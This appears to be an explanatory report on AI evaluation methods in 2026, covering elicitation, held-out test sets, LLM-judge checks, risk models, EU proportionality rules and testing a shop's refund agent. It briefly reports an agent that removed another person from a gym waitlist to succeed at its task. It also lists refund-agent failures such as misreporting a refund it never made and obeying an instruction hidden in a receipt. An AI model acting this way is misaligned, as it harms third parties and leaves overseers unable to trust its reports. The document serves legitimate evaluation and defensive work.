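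Generating answers involves choosing a prompt and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers). Whether these should be the same for both models depends on the objective. If the hospitals plan to write one prompt and use it with whichever model is cheapest that year, the firm should test both models with that prompt. If they will adapt the prompt to the model they buy, the firm should test each model with a prompt that suits it, because a poor score with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what a model could do with a better one.

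Separate prompts also create a risk that the firm will work harder on one model than on the other. In the Network's first joint exercise, the same model scored 9.4 points higher on the same reading test with the American team's improved prompt than with the British team's plain one. If the firm put that much more work into prompting one of two equally good models, it could mistake the effect of its own effort for a difference between them. The Network asks evaluators to document every change and its effect, which lets readers look for such an imbalance, but it doesn't require equal effort. The firm could decide in advance to allow the same number of prompt attempts for each model.

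Identical scoring also does not guarantee equal treatment. For example, a script that takes the last line of each reply as the answer penalises a model that ends its replies with an offer of further help. An LLM judge may likewise be more lenient towards one model's style. The firm should therefore check the grader on each model's answers separately.

### How UK AISI elicits ability

The Network's advice on elicitation relies partly on UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. UK AISI introduced the protocol because its teams had used inconsistent methods and because lessons from one model or task often did not apply to another. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have.

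The protocol is a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline to measure improvement against, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They then try to fix the worst failures and test prompting techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They can also give the model tools, have it write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise one another. UK AISI's researchers report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. Some of the advice on prompts and scaffolds is still a matter of craft, and UK AISI treats it as evolving norms.

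The pharmacy test might start with a prompt that simply asks the model to list the interactions. A patient who takes eight medicines has 28 possible pairs, so a better prompt might tell the model to check each pair in turn. Access to a drug database would probably help more, but the firm should allow it only if the hospitals' product will have one. UK AISI mainly wants to avoid underestimating what a skilled attacker could achieve, whereas the pharmacy test only needs to measure how well the model would perform in the hospitals' product.

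### The price of holding questions back

While it tries out prompts, the firm has to avoid fitting them to the questions it will use for the final score. The Network calls a failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends three sets of items with no overlap:

| Set | Network's starting point | Of the 100 cases | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
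| Tuning | 70–80% | 70 | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 25 | The final score only |

The sets need to be separate because choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same cases inflates the score. Suppose the firm tries ten prompts on all 100 cases, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with each. Each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the ten would average about 86%, and the firm would report a six-point gain that did not exist. Scores on the same cases usually rise and fall together, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would grow with the number of prompts.

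Holding questions back removes this bias but makes the score less precise. If the model gets 21 of the 25 evaluation cases right, its score is 84%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 65% to 94%. That is about twice as wide as the interval for 84 right out of 100, which runs from about 76% to 90%.

On such a small benchmark, setting cases aside for a separate score may even make the result less accurate. A score on 25 cases has a standard deviation of 8 points when the true rate is 80%, more than the six points of inflation in the example. The separate score is still better to report, because its interval shows its uncertainty, whereas a tuned score's interval doesn't show the inflation. But 25 cases are too few for choosing between the models. When both models are tested on the same 25 cases, one must lead by at least six cases, or 24 points, to pass an exact paired test at the 5% level,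 and a six-case lead passes only if the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails.

In a footnote, the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. With 1,000 cases, a 75% tuning set would leave at most 250 for evaluation, giving a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If 70 tuning cases and 5 exploratory ones are enough, evaluating on the other 925 would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points.

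With only 100 cases, the firm could tune on 30 and hold back 65, which would reduce the margin to about 9 points but make it more likely to pick an inferior prompt. The firm could also use cross-validation, a standard machine learning method that the Network does not discuss. The firm would tune on four-fifths of the cases, score the remaining fifth, and repeat this until it had scored every case once. This uses all the data but requires tuning five times, and each round may produce a different prompt. The result would then describe the firm's tuning method rather than any single prompt.

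### Checking an LLM judge against people

The pharmacy cases have open-ended answers, so the firm cannot grade them with a simple script. It could use an LLM judge with a detailed rubric, and the Network then expects it to compare the judge's decisions with human ones on a representative sample. Suppose pharmacists grade 100 randomly chosen answers from the tuning runs without seeing the judge's verdicts:

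| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists accept | 83 | 1 |
| Pharmacists reject | 7 | 9 |

As in the Japanese safety tests, the judge misses many bad answers despite high overall agreement. It agrees with the pharmacists on 92 of 100 answers but accepts 7 of the 16 bad ones, so it gives the model a score of 90% instead of 84%. The sample has only 16 bad answers, so the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from 23% to 67%. A representative sample works for estimating the overall score, but to measure the miss rate the firm would also have to deliberately collect more bad answers. The Network does not say how large the sample should be or how much agreement is enough.

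Besides improving the rubric or adding more judges, the Network suggests prediction-powered inference. This method uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automatic ones:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Here f is the judge's verdict and y is the human's, each 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one. The judge alone grades N answers, and both the judge and a person grade another n, drawn at random from the same pool. The first term is the judge's average score, and the second is the average correction.

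Suppose a larger benchmark yields 1,100 answers, of which pharmacists grade 100 with the results in the table. The judge accepts 90% of the other 1,000. The correction is minus 6 points, so the estimate is 84%. Its margin is about 5.7 points, compared with 7.2 points for the 100 human grades alone. About 157 human grades would give the same margin, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts improved precision only as much as about 57 more human grades would have, though a more accurate judge would contribute more.

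The firm would gain little from using the judge on its 25 evaluation cases. Even with five answers per case from each model, there are only 250 answers, which pharmacists could grade themselves. The judge would be more useful during tuning, when the firm may produce thousands of answers. The Network treats the decision to automate grading as a separate step and regards automated tests as a complement to manual ones.

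### Code and trial runs

The firm writes its test code in separate modules, so that it can replace the model or the grader without rewriting everything else, and documents the code's known limitations. It also numbers each version. In the Network's example, the first digit of a label such as v1.0.0 marks major design changes, the second marks additions or adjustments, and the third marks bug fixes. Even a bug fix can change scores considerably. When Singapore corrected its settings and its answer-extraction script in the first joint exercise, its mathematics score rose by 6.3 points.

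The firm then tries the test on a few cases before paying for a full run. The Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until the settings are right. Each log should record the exact version of the code and the type of run, so that the firm does not count a tuning run in the final score. If the firm uses an LLM judge, it should keep the judge's logs too.

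A trial can also reveal that the firm is testing a copy of the model that isn't working properly. Hosting companies differ in numerical precision and context length, but the software that runs the model may also have a bug, or the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends may be wrong. These faults are especially a risk when evaluators host a model themselves, though commercial providers can also change their configuration. The model still answers, but less well, so the average score does not show the cause.

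The Network advises evaluators to compare results on the exploratory set with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large discrepancies. The advice is sound, but the firm's five exploratory cases are too few. They can expose a model that produces gibberish but can't reliably detect a moderate decline. If a fault reduced a model's true accuracy from 84% to 60%, the model would still get at least four of the five cases right about a third of the time. The firm would do better to run several hundred questions from a public benchmark for which the developer has reported a score and its settings. Contamination matters less here than in the main test, because the firm is only checking whether it has the same model the developer tested.

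### The full run and repeated answers

For the full run, the firm freezes the prompt, settings and rubric, and gives each model the 25 evaluation cases several times. How it then combines the answers can change which model looks better. Suppose it collects five answers per case. The cheap model is always right on 21 cases and always wrong on four, while the expensive model has an 84% chance of being right on each attempt at every case.

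| How the firm combines five answers | Cheap model | Expensive model (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| At least one right (pass@5) | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Majority right | 84% | 97% |
| All five right | 84% | 42% |

Mean accuracy is closest to normal use here, because a pharmacist will usually ask each question once. Pass@5 would make the expensive model look nearly perfect, but one right answer in five helps pharmacists only if they can tell which one it is. Pass@k makes more sense for cyberattack tests, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Majority voting is relevant only if the hospitals' product will ask the model several times and compare the answers.

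The hospitals may also care about consistency, as the Princeton University researchers argued. The cheap model's errors are predictable, so staff could learn which kinds of case to check by hand, whereas the expensive model could fail on any case. The Network leaves the choice of metric to evaluators, who should match it to what they intend to measure and report both the metric and how they combined answers. It suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

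### Debugging when the final questions are in use

The Network expects evaluators to look for faults throughout the test, mainly by reading transcripts, with help from automated scanners when there are too many to read by hand. Most of the faults it lists also appeared in the joint exercises and CAISI's reviews, including shortcuts, formatting errors and misread instructions. It also asks evaluators to report any case in which a model's output mentions that it is being tested, and to discuss how evaluation awareness might affect validity. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which researchers do not yet know how to measure.

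The Network does not fully resolve how to debug the final run. If the firm reads the transcripts of the 25 evaluation cases, sees why the model failed, and rewrites the prompt, those cases have become tuning data. But if a file failed to load, leaving the error in the score would make no sense. In its earlier guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) distinguished "spurious" failures, which do not reflect the model's ability, from "real" bottlenecks. Under these guidelines, evaluators may correct spurious failures even in the final test. They should make a good-faith effort to reduce real ones on the development set (METR's name for the tuning data), and then leave any that remain.

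Whether a failure is spurious depends on the claim being tested. If a case mentions a fatal overdose and the model refuses to answer, the refusal may be spurious in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker might bypass it. For the hospitals it is a real failure, since their pharmacists would get the same refusal. METR also lets evaluators count spurious failures as successes. That is reasonable where underestimating a model is the worse mistake, but it could make a product look better than it is, so the pharmacy firm should instead fix the fault and rerun the case.

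### What the guide leaves out

After these steps, the hospitals have a score of 84% for one of the models, with an interval of 65% to 94%. The Network left the interpretation of results out of the guide's scope, so it gives the firm little help in deciding whether this score is good enough. If pharmacists score 88% on the same cases, the model might be better or worse than they are. The NIST draft has a part on analysis and reporting, and NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* covers the uncertainty in benchmark scores in more depth, but the hospitals would still have to decide how many missed interactions they can accept.

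The Network also gives no advice on building new tests. If the firm had found only the old licensing exam, it would have had to write its own cases or use a test that did not fit its purpose. Evals-Consensus, the group behind the Delphi study, published guidance in June 2026 that covers how to build, maintain and report evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

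*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) also excludes red-teaming, agents, assessments by experts, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and open-world evaluations from its scope. Several of these matter as much to the hospitals as the benchmark does. A model can identify drug interactions correctly and still reveal patient records to someone who words a request cleverly, which safeguard testing would need to check. Pharmacists may also become less careful when they use a good model, and only a study of people at work would show whether they make fewer mistakes with it. The Network acknowledges that evaluators may need several kinds of test and recommends a "layered" approach, but it explains how to carry out only one layer.

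The July guide also gives no advice on translating items or checking a judge in another language, although one of the February principles was about language and the Network does not list it among the exclusions. The members mention languages when describing where people build and use AI. The firm could follow every step in English and still know little about how the model handles a prescription note in Korean.

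The omission of agents may be the most temporary. The Network considers many of its practices useful for evaluating agents, but refers evaluators to the NIST draft, METR and academic work for questions such as scaffold design. UK AISI described the July guide as the Network's first and said members would next agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents.

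## 2026: which risks to test and how much testing is enough

The Network's July guide helps an evaluator who already knows what to test, but it does not discuss which tasks matter for public safety. An institute with a few weeks and a fixed budget has to choose from hundreds of possible tests and then decide when it has tested enough.

### From a measured ability to harm

One way to choose is to write down a risk model, which traces the path from a measured ability to harm. Suppose an institute fears that criminals will use a new model to write messages that trick people into sending money. The model adds to the harm only if every step below holds, and each step needs different evidence:

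| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can write convincing fraudulent messages | Benchmark score |
| Criminals can get it to do so despite its refusals | Safeguard test |
| They do better with it than with their existing tools | Human uplift study |
| People who receive the messages send money | Study with volunteers, police records |
| Banks do not stop the payments | Bank data |

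A benchmark score supports only the first step, that the model has the ability. A model that scores 90% may still refuse to help criminals, or may write no better than they already do. A low score can be more informative, because the harm needs every step to hold, but only if the evaluator elicited the ability well.

Rough figures show which steps deserve more testing. Suppose 200 criminals try the model, half of them get it to help, and each of those sends 10,000 messages. If one recipient in 10,000 sends €2,000 and banks stop 40% of the payments, the victims lose

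200 × 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €120,000.

If, without the model, the same criminals would have sent as many messages but received half as many payments, the model is responsible for €60,000 of this loss. No benchmark provides any of these numbers. If the institute knows only that between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 recipients will pay, the total loss could be anything from €12,000 to €1.2 million. A study of how volunteers respond to such messages might narrow that range, but doubling the number of benchmark questions would not.

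An ability shown in a test may also have a different effect from the one people expect. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that a result at one level, such as an agent's skill in the laboratory, may not carry over to another, such as its effect on the people who use it. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it shows that such a gap can exist, but not how large it is for current models.

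### Should every evaluation have a risk model?

The Network's members left this question open in February 2026. The argument in favour is that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, points out that a model can score below the best models on general benchmarks and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. A general reasoning test might also miss a model's ability to provide dangerous biological information, which a test designed for that risk would reveal. Designing such a test requires biologists, so the risk model also affects whom the evaluator needs to hire.

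A risk model also helps an evaluator choose among existing evaluations. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, on subjects from social bias to flattery of the user. Many cover only a narrow problem, and many contain questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. An evaluator who runs the easiest ones to install will get many scores without knowing which ones relate to a likely harm.

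Attendees in San Diego had objected that not every evaluation measures risk. A company comparing how well two models translate contracts, for example, doesn't need to explain how translation could lead to disaster. If a rule required that explanation, the company would probably write one to comply and run the same test as before.

ISED avoids this problem by asking evaluators to state which "opportunities or risks" they are testing a model against. For the translation test, that statement could be a sentence about the intended use. Such a statement seems the right minimum for every evaluation. Evaluators need a full risk model only when they draw a conclusion about harm, and it is hard to see how they could justify that conclusion without one. A score for fraudulent writing does not support the claim "this model will increase fraud" until someone has argued for the remaining steps between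 the two.

A more serious objection is that the risk model may be wrong. In the fraud example, the institute assumed that criminals would use the AI model to write messages. If they instead use it to find lonely people on social media and keep up conversations with them for weeks, the institute could test perfectly how well the model writes single messages and still miss the danger. A general benchmark at least does not depend on one guess about what criminals will do.

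Vanschoren accepts that fixed tests may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled attackers may get round them, and also recommends red-teaming and monitoring after release. Both can reveal information that contradicts the risk model. An institute could also set aside part of its budget for testers who have not read the risk model and may try whatever they like. If they keep finding harms that the risk model left out, the institute should revise it before spending more on the planned tests.

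On which risks to test, ISED refers readers to a post by the EU AI Office's Safety Unit in the same series by Network members. The AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It hired a consultancy to develop risk models, and evaluations tailored to them, to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*. Risk models suit that task because a regulator that wants a company to change a model needs an argument that the model could cause harm, and a high test score alone does not provide one.

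### Proportionality as a way to choose tests

In the EU, how much testing is enough is also a legal question. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate "systemic" risks, meaning those with a significant impact on, for example, public health, security or society as a whole. EU law also requires the regulator to act proportionately, which means fitting its demands to its aims. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), published in *Science*, turns this principle into criteria for AI tests. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, who work for the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service), wrote it in a personal capacity.

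Proportionality has three legal steps, which Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises as follows:

1. Suitability: whether an evaluation provides enough information about a specific risk.
2. Necessity: whether another evaluation would provide comparable information while being less intrusive or using fewer resources.
3. Balancing: whether the information is worth the burden.

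Suppose the AI Office wants a company to test whether criminals can get past its model's refusals. A benchmark of persuasive writing is unsuitable because it doesn't measure refusals. Two other tests find about the same number of weaknesses, but one requires access to the model's weights and the other only an ordinary user account. The test that requires the weights is therefore unnecessary. The office then has to weigh the benefit of the remaining test against its burden on the company. If the test would take three months and the possible harm is small, the office may have to do without it, even though there is no less burdensome alternative.

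The same reasoning applies to how demanding a test should be. The Joint Research Centre illustrates this with a graph in which each curve is one type of evaluation and each point on it is a particular version, such as one with more samples. For a simple benchmark, the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so halving it costs four times as much. If each item costs €5 and the model gets about half of them right:

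| Items | Cost | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €500 | 9.8 points |
| 400 | €2,000 | 4.9 points |
| 1,600 | €8,000 | 2.5 points |
| 6,400 | €32,000 | 1.2 points |

Going from 1,600 to 6,400 items costs another €24,000 and narrows the margin by little more than one point. An institute that has not yet tested the model's refusals would almost certainly learn more by spending the money on that. The table also suggests stopping when a different test would provide more information for the same money, or when no plausible result would change what happens next.

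Agents cost much more to evaluate. Chen and colleagues report that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits to evaluate on ExploitBench, not counting the engineering work to set up and maintain the test. At these prices, most evaluators cannot afford to run every available test on every new model.

Mougan and colleagues want researchers who develop evaluations to document how effective and burdensome each one is and to compare it with others. Burden is fairly easy to record in hours and euros, but informational value is harder because it has no common unit. For example, a benchmark may narrow an estimate by two points, while a red-teaming exercise may find one severe weakness without estimating how many others exist. The necessity step compares only evaluations of similar informational value, so it cannot be used to choose between these two. The balancing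 step can, but the company and the public may weigh the two differently.

The value of a test is also uncertain until someone has run it. A test that finds nothing looks like a waste of money afterwards, though running it may have been right. An evaluator can partly address this by asking beforehand what each possible result would lead to.

### Start with the decision, then test lightly

The French institute INESIA contributed *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* to the Network's series. According to UK AISI, the paper advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to establish first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. It then recommends using light tests to find out quickly whether there is a signal that justifies deeper testing, and stating the limitations clearly in the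 report.

The first part of this advice can save a lot of work. Suppose a financial regulator plans to warn the public about AI-written fraud whatever the institute finds. Testing the model's writing would not change that decision. But if the regulator will order banks to delay large payments if it learns that criminals can easily bypass the model's refusals, the institute should test the refusals. It can stop once it knows whether bypassing them is easy, even if the exact success rate is still uncertain.

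Institutes could take this too far. A test that affects no decision today may reveal a trend that matters next year, and an institute that tests only what officials ask about will rarely discover a danger they haven't thought of. Tests can also inform the decision to warn the government about abilities it does not expect, but only if the institute includes that decision on its list.

### What a light test misses

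The second part of INESIA's advice, to test further where a light test finds a signal, depends on how often a light test misses something important. If a model shows a dangerous ability in 1% of independent attempts, a test with 50 attempts will miss it 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and one with 300 attempts will miss it 5% of the time. If the ability appears only once in 1,000 attempts, even 300 attempts will miss it 74% of the time, while an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts will almost certainly see it. ISED notes that evaluators need to distinguish this kind of misuse, in which people ask a model for the same thing in hundreds of different ways, from a single trial.

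More attempts do not help if the test's settings hide the ability, as a limit of 2.5 million tokens would have done in UK AISI's cyber tests. A light test should therefore use fewer tasks but keep elicitation strong. Suppose an evaluator can use 100 million tokens, enough for 40 attempts of 2.5 million or 10 attempts of 10 million. If the agent needs the full 10 million tokens to complete a task, and succeeds 30% of the time when it has them, all 40 short attempts will fail, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 10 long attempts succeeds (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The short attempts would be better for detecting a rare success on an easier task. An evaluator who does not know which kind of ability to expect could divide the tokens between short and long attempts.

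Light tests also need a rule for what counts as a signal. Suppose an institute screens 100 models, of which 10 have a dangerous ability. A light test uses one unit of resources, while a deep test uses 20 and is always right.

| Approach | Models tested in depth | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep test for every model | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Strict rule: flags 7 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 others | 25 | 600 | 3 |
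| Cautious rule: flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 45 of the 90 others | 54 | 1,180 | 1 |

The strict rule costs 70% less than testing every model in depth but misses three dangerous models. The cautious rule catches two of those three for another 580 units, or 290 per model, so it is worth the money if missing a dangerous model does more than 290 units of damage. Missing one may not do that much damage if the risk is embarrassing chatbot replies, but it surely does if the risk is help with a biological weapon, for which even testing every model in depth may be justified.

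In practice the institute would not know how many dangerous models its rule had missed. UK AISI's tiered testing of 2024 had the same weakness. To find out, the institute could take a random sample of the models that passed the light test and test those in depth too. With the strict rule, three of the 75 models that passed are dangerous, so testing eight of them would usually find none. But over several years, such checks would show whether the light test misses few dangerous models or many.

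A different remedy is to base the depth of testing on the possible harm as well as the first result. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also recommends starting with a small sample. But it recommends matching the extent of testing to the likelihood and impact of each failure, and testing higher-risk products in more depth, including unusual cases. Evaluators following this approach would test a hospital's prescription tool thoroughly even if the first 50 cases went well.

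Vanschoren would reserve rigorous, costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. This spares the makers of small models an expense that might stop them from competing. But by Vanschoren's own argument, a model below the threshold can still be dangerous. If its maker presents it as a general assistant, it meets neither condition and doesn't get the tests that might reveal the danger. A short safety test for every model, with strong elicitation on a few tasks, would reduce this gap at modest cost.

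Whatever rule sets how much testing is enough, a light test that finds nothing supports only a narrow conclusion. If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts with 10 million tokens each, evaluators can report that result but can't conclude that the model is incapable of the task. INESIA's advice to state limitations is therefore especially important for such tests, because their readers have the least reason to ask further questions.

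### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines light and deep testing in one process. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted. Companies that sign the Code run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they describe and justify in advance. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a larger group of users or access to a new tool. The light evaluations need not meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3 of the chapter.

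Signatories also monitor the model after its release and take account of serious incidents. They must broaden or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one, if the light evaluations, the monitoring or the incidents show a need for it. The company can therefore still discover an ability that a light test missed, though perhaps only after the ability has done harm.

Unlike INESIA's advice, the Code says a signatory has to carry out a full assessment before release even if the light tests found nothing. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It does not have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still valid. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the decision on acceptability uses risk tiers with safety margins. For example,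 a company that regards a score of 85% as unacceptable would, with a ten-point margin, act at 75%. This leaves some room for sampling error and for users who find a better prompt than the company did.

Companies must always assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Because the list is fixed, a company cannot leave out an inconvenient subject. The list excludes most everyday harms. Manipulation counts only if it causes significant harm on a large scale, so a fraud that costs its victims €120,000 would not qualify.

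Evaluations for the full assessment must meet the Code's requirements on validity, reproducibility and elicitation. For a test of harmful manipulation, internal validity could require people to check a sample of the judge's decisions. External validity could require long conversations instead of single messages, because manipulation may take many exchanges. For reproducibility, the company would have to record the exact version of the model and all its settings. The company can use RAND's 2025 suggestions to turn these requirements into a test plan, but it may also meet them in another way.

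In the chapter's introduction, signatories also accept that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A light test can sometimes do that. If a model with good tools and a large token budget fails even the easiest hacking tasks, the company hardly needs an uplift study with professional hackers. But if the model solves some easy tasks and fails the hard ones in 50 attempts, the result is far from conclusive.

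Two principles in the introduction can conflict. Proportionality ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk, while the precautionary principle says that a lack of good data is no reason to ignore a risk. When evidence is thin, a company that wants to follow both has to know how large a risk is to decide how much to test, but it needs tests to estimate that. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A company that expects to reach the next tier within a year has a reason to prepare deeper tests now, even if its current model passes the light ones.

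### Legal duty and voluntary good practice

Evaluators face no penalty for ignoring the Network's principles or its July guide. Signing the Code is also voluntary, but a provider of one of the most advanced models that does not sign must still evaluate systemic risks and show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, request information and measures from providers, and impose sanctions.

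The duty gives the regulator access that a voluntary institute has to negotiate. Signatories report their measures to the AI Office, while UK AISI depends largely on what developers agree to share. The duty also sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise test very little when a competitor is about to release a model. But a company that has to satisfy a regulator may choose the tests it can most easily document and defend, instead of the ones most likely to reveal a problem. Proportionality also limits what the regulator can require. A voluntary institute can spend a month on an unlikely risk because one of its researchers is worried about it, but the AI Office has to justify requiring a company to do the same.

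The duty also covers few companies. The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the duty to the most advanced models. Otherwise, the AI Office might have to divide its attention among many models that pose no unusual danger. The duty gives little direct help to hospitals, banks and other buyers, because the chapter applies to models and not to complete systems. Signatories do, however, have to consider the software into which others may build their model.

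A legal duty also does little if the regulator cannot check compliance. When the Code appeared, its chairs supported a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The unit later had just over 40 of the office's roughly 140 employees, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs cited UK AISI as an example to follow because it had recruited leading experts from AI companies even though it had no regulation to enforce. An institute without legal powers may therefore be better at finding flaws in a company's test than a regulator that can fine the company for them.

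External evaluators could make up for some of the shortage if the AI Office can tell which of them are competent. In mid-2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications that external evaluators of these models should have. It looked for people who had done in-depth work such as red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of a model's internal workings, or who had a strong record of writing on how to govern such evaluations.

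## 2026: testing a complete system in its setting

The safety chapter of the EU Code applies to models, but the customers of a bank or a shop use an AI system, the complete product built around a model. The Network's members had not settled how to test such systems. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute proposed a method adapted from the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for media and digital industry.

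### Why a model's score may not carry over

An online electronics shop might use a customer-service agent to answer questions about returns, look up orders and issue refunds. The model did not learn the shop's returns policy in training, so the system searches the shop's documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search returns last year's policy, even an excellent model will probably give the customer the wrong deadline.

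Good retrieval can also make up for a weaker model. Suppose that, when given the right passage, a strong model answers 97% of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 92%. Without the passage, each answers only 20% correctly. If the strong model's search tool finds the right passage 90% of the time, the system answers 89% of questions correctly (0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.20). A system with the weaker model and a search tool that finds the passage 98% of the time answers 91% correctly.

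The other parts of the system can help or harm in the same way. An output filter can stop a model's abusive reply, but it can also block an honest complaint about an exploding battery. A payment tool that rejects any refund larger than the order price limits the damage from a model's arithmetic mistakes. An agent with a memory may treat last month's goodwill payment as a rule. Real customers leave out order numbers, lose their temper and sometimes lie, and benchmark questions rarely represent this well.

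The Singapore AI Safety Institute concludes that a high leaderboard rank does not show that a system is ready for use. It bases this on reasoning about how systems work and has not measured how often model scores are misleading. To measure that, researchers would have to compare many products' model scores with their scores as complete systems. Until then, a model's score is reasonable evidence for drawing up a shortlist, and IMDA suggests using the developer's own test results to estimate how likely each risk is.

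### What could go wrong with a refund

The evaluator begins with the ways in which this particular system could fail. IMDA lists five common risks of applications built on language models, to which the institute adds wrong or unauthorised actions by agents:

| Risk | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | It invents a 60-day return period |
| Bias | It rejects more valid claims from people who write poor English |
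| Undesirable content | It insults an angry customer |
| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's address |
| Adversarial prompts | It obeys an instruction hidden in an uploaded receipt |
| Wrong or unauthorised action | It refunds the wrong order, or reports a refund that it never made |

The refund agent needs thorough testing because it deals with the public, has access to a payment system and acts without a person's approval, all of which IMDA counts as reasons for concern. The shop could have staff approve every refund over €100, but the evaluator should then test the approval step too, because IMDA warns that people who review many outputs may tire or come to trust the machine too much. The evaluator could, for example, plant some wrong refunds among the requests that staff receive.

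### A copy of the shop

The test environment should resemble the real one as closely as possible without involving real customers or money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do, and to reproduce its tools, filters, memory and earlier conversations. For the shop, that means an imitation payment system and invented orders. Singapore and South Korea had used imitation tools in their joint test of office agents.

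The imitation has to include the real tools' faults. If the shop's payment system sometimes issues a refund but times out before confirming it, an agent that tries again will refund the customer twice. An imitation that always responds immediately would not reveal this error.

### Test cases that resemble real requests

The Singapore AI Safety Institute wants test data to match the system's purpose, cover all relevant topics and kinds of failure, and reflect how people actually use the system. The evaluator could list three types of request (valid, invalid and unclear) and four types of customer (clear, vague, angry and dishonest), then write several cases for each of the 12 combinations. An evaluator who instead copied a week of real conversations would get mostly easy requests and might get no dishonest customers.

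As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but not rare ones. An evaluator would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. IMDA therefore recommends adding red-teaming, and in some cases automated simulation, where rare faults would matter.

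Real data are often scarce or confidential, so evaluators may start with a small set of good cases and have a language model write variations. The institute advises checking the variations against real logs and expert judgement. This matters for the refund agent because a model that writes questions from the returns policy will tend to use the policy's words, which makes the right passage easy to find. A customer may write only that the headphones are rubbish, without using the word "refund".

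### Scoring the result and the way to it

Suppose the policy allows returns within 14 days, and a customer who bought headphones 20 days ago claims to have bought them last week. The agent should refuse the refund. But the evaluator also has to check how the agent reached that decision, because an agent that refused without looking up the order was right by luck and would also turn away customers who are entitled to a refund.

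An AI agent can get a good outcome for its user by taking steps that harm someone else. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that an agent trying to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

How strictly to score the path depends on the agent's design. If the shop has set a fixed sequence of steps, the evaluator can check whether the agent followed it. For an agent that plans its own work, the Singapore AI Safety Institute considers this check misleading and prefers milestones, such as whether the order record is correct at the end. The refund agent probably needs both. It can read the policy before or after it finds the order, but it must confirm the customer's identity before it reveals anything about the order.

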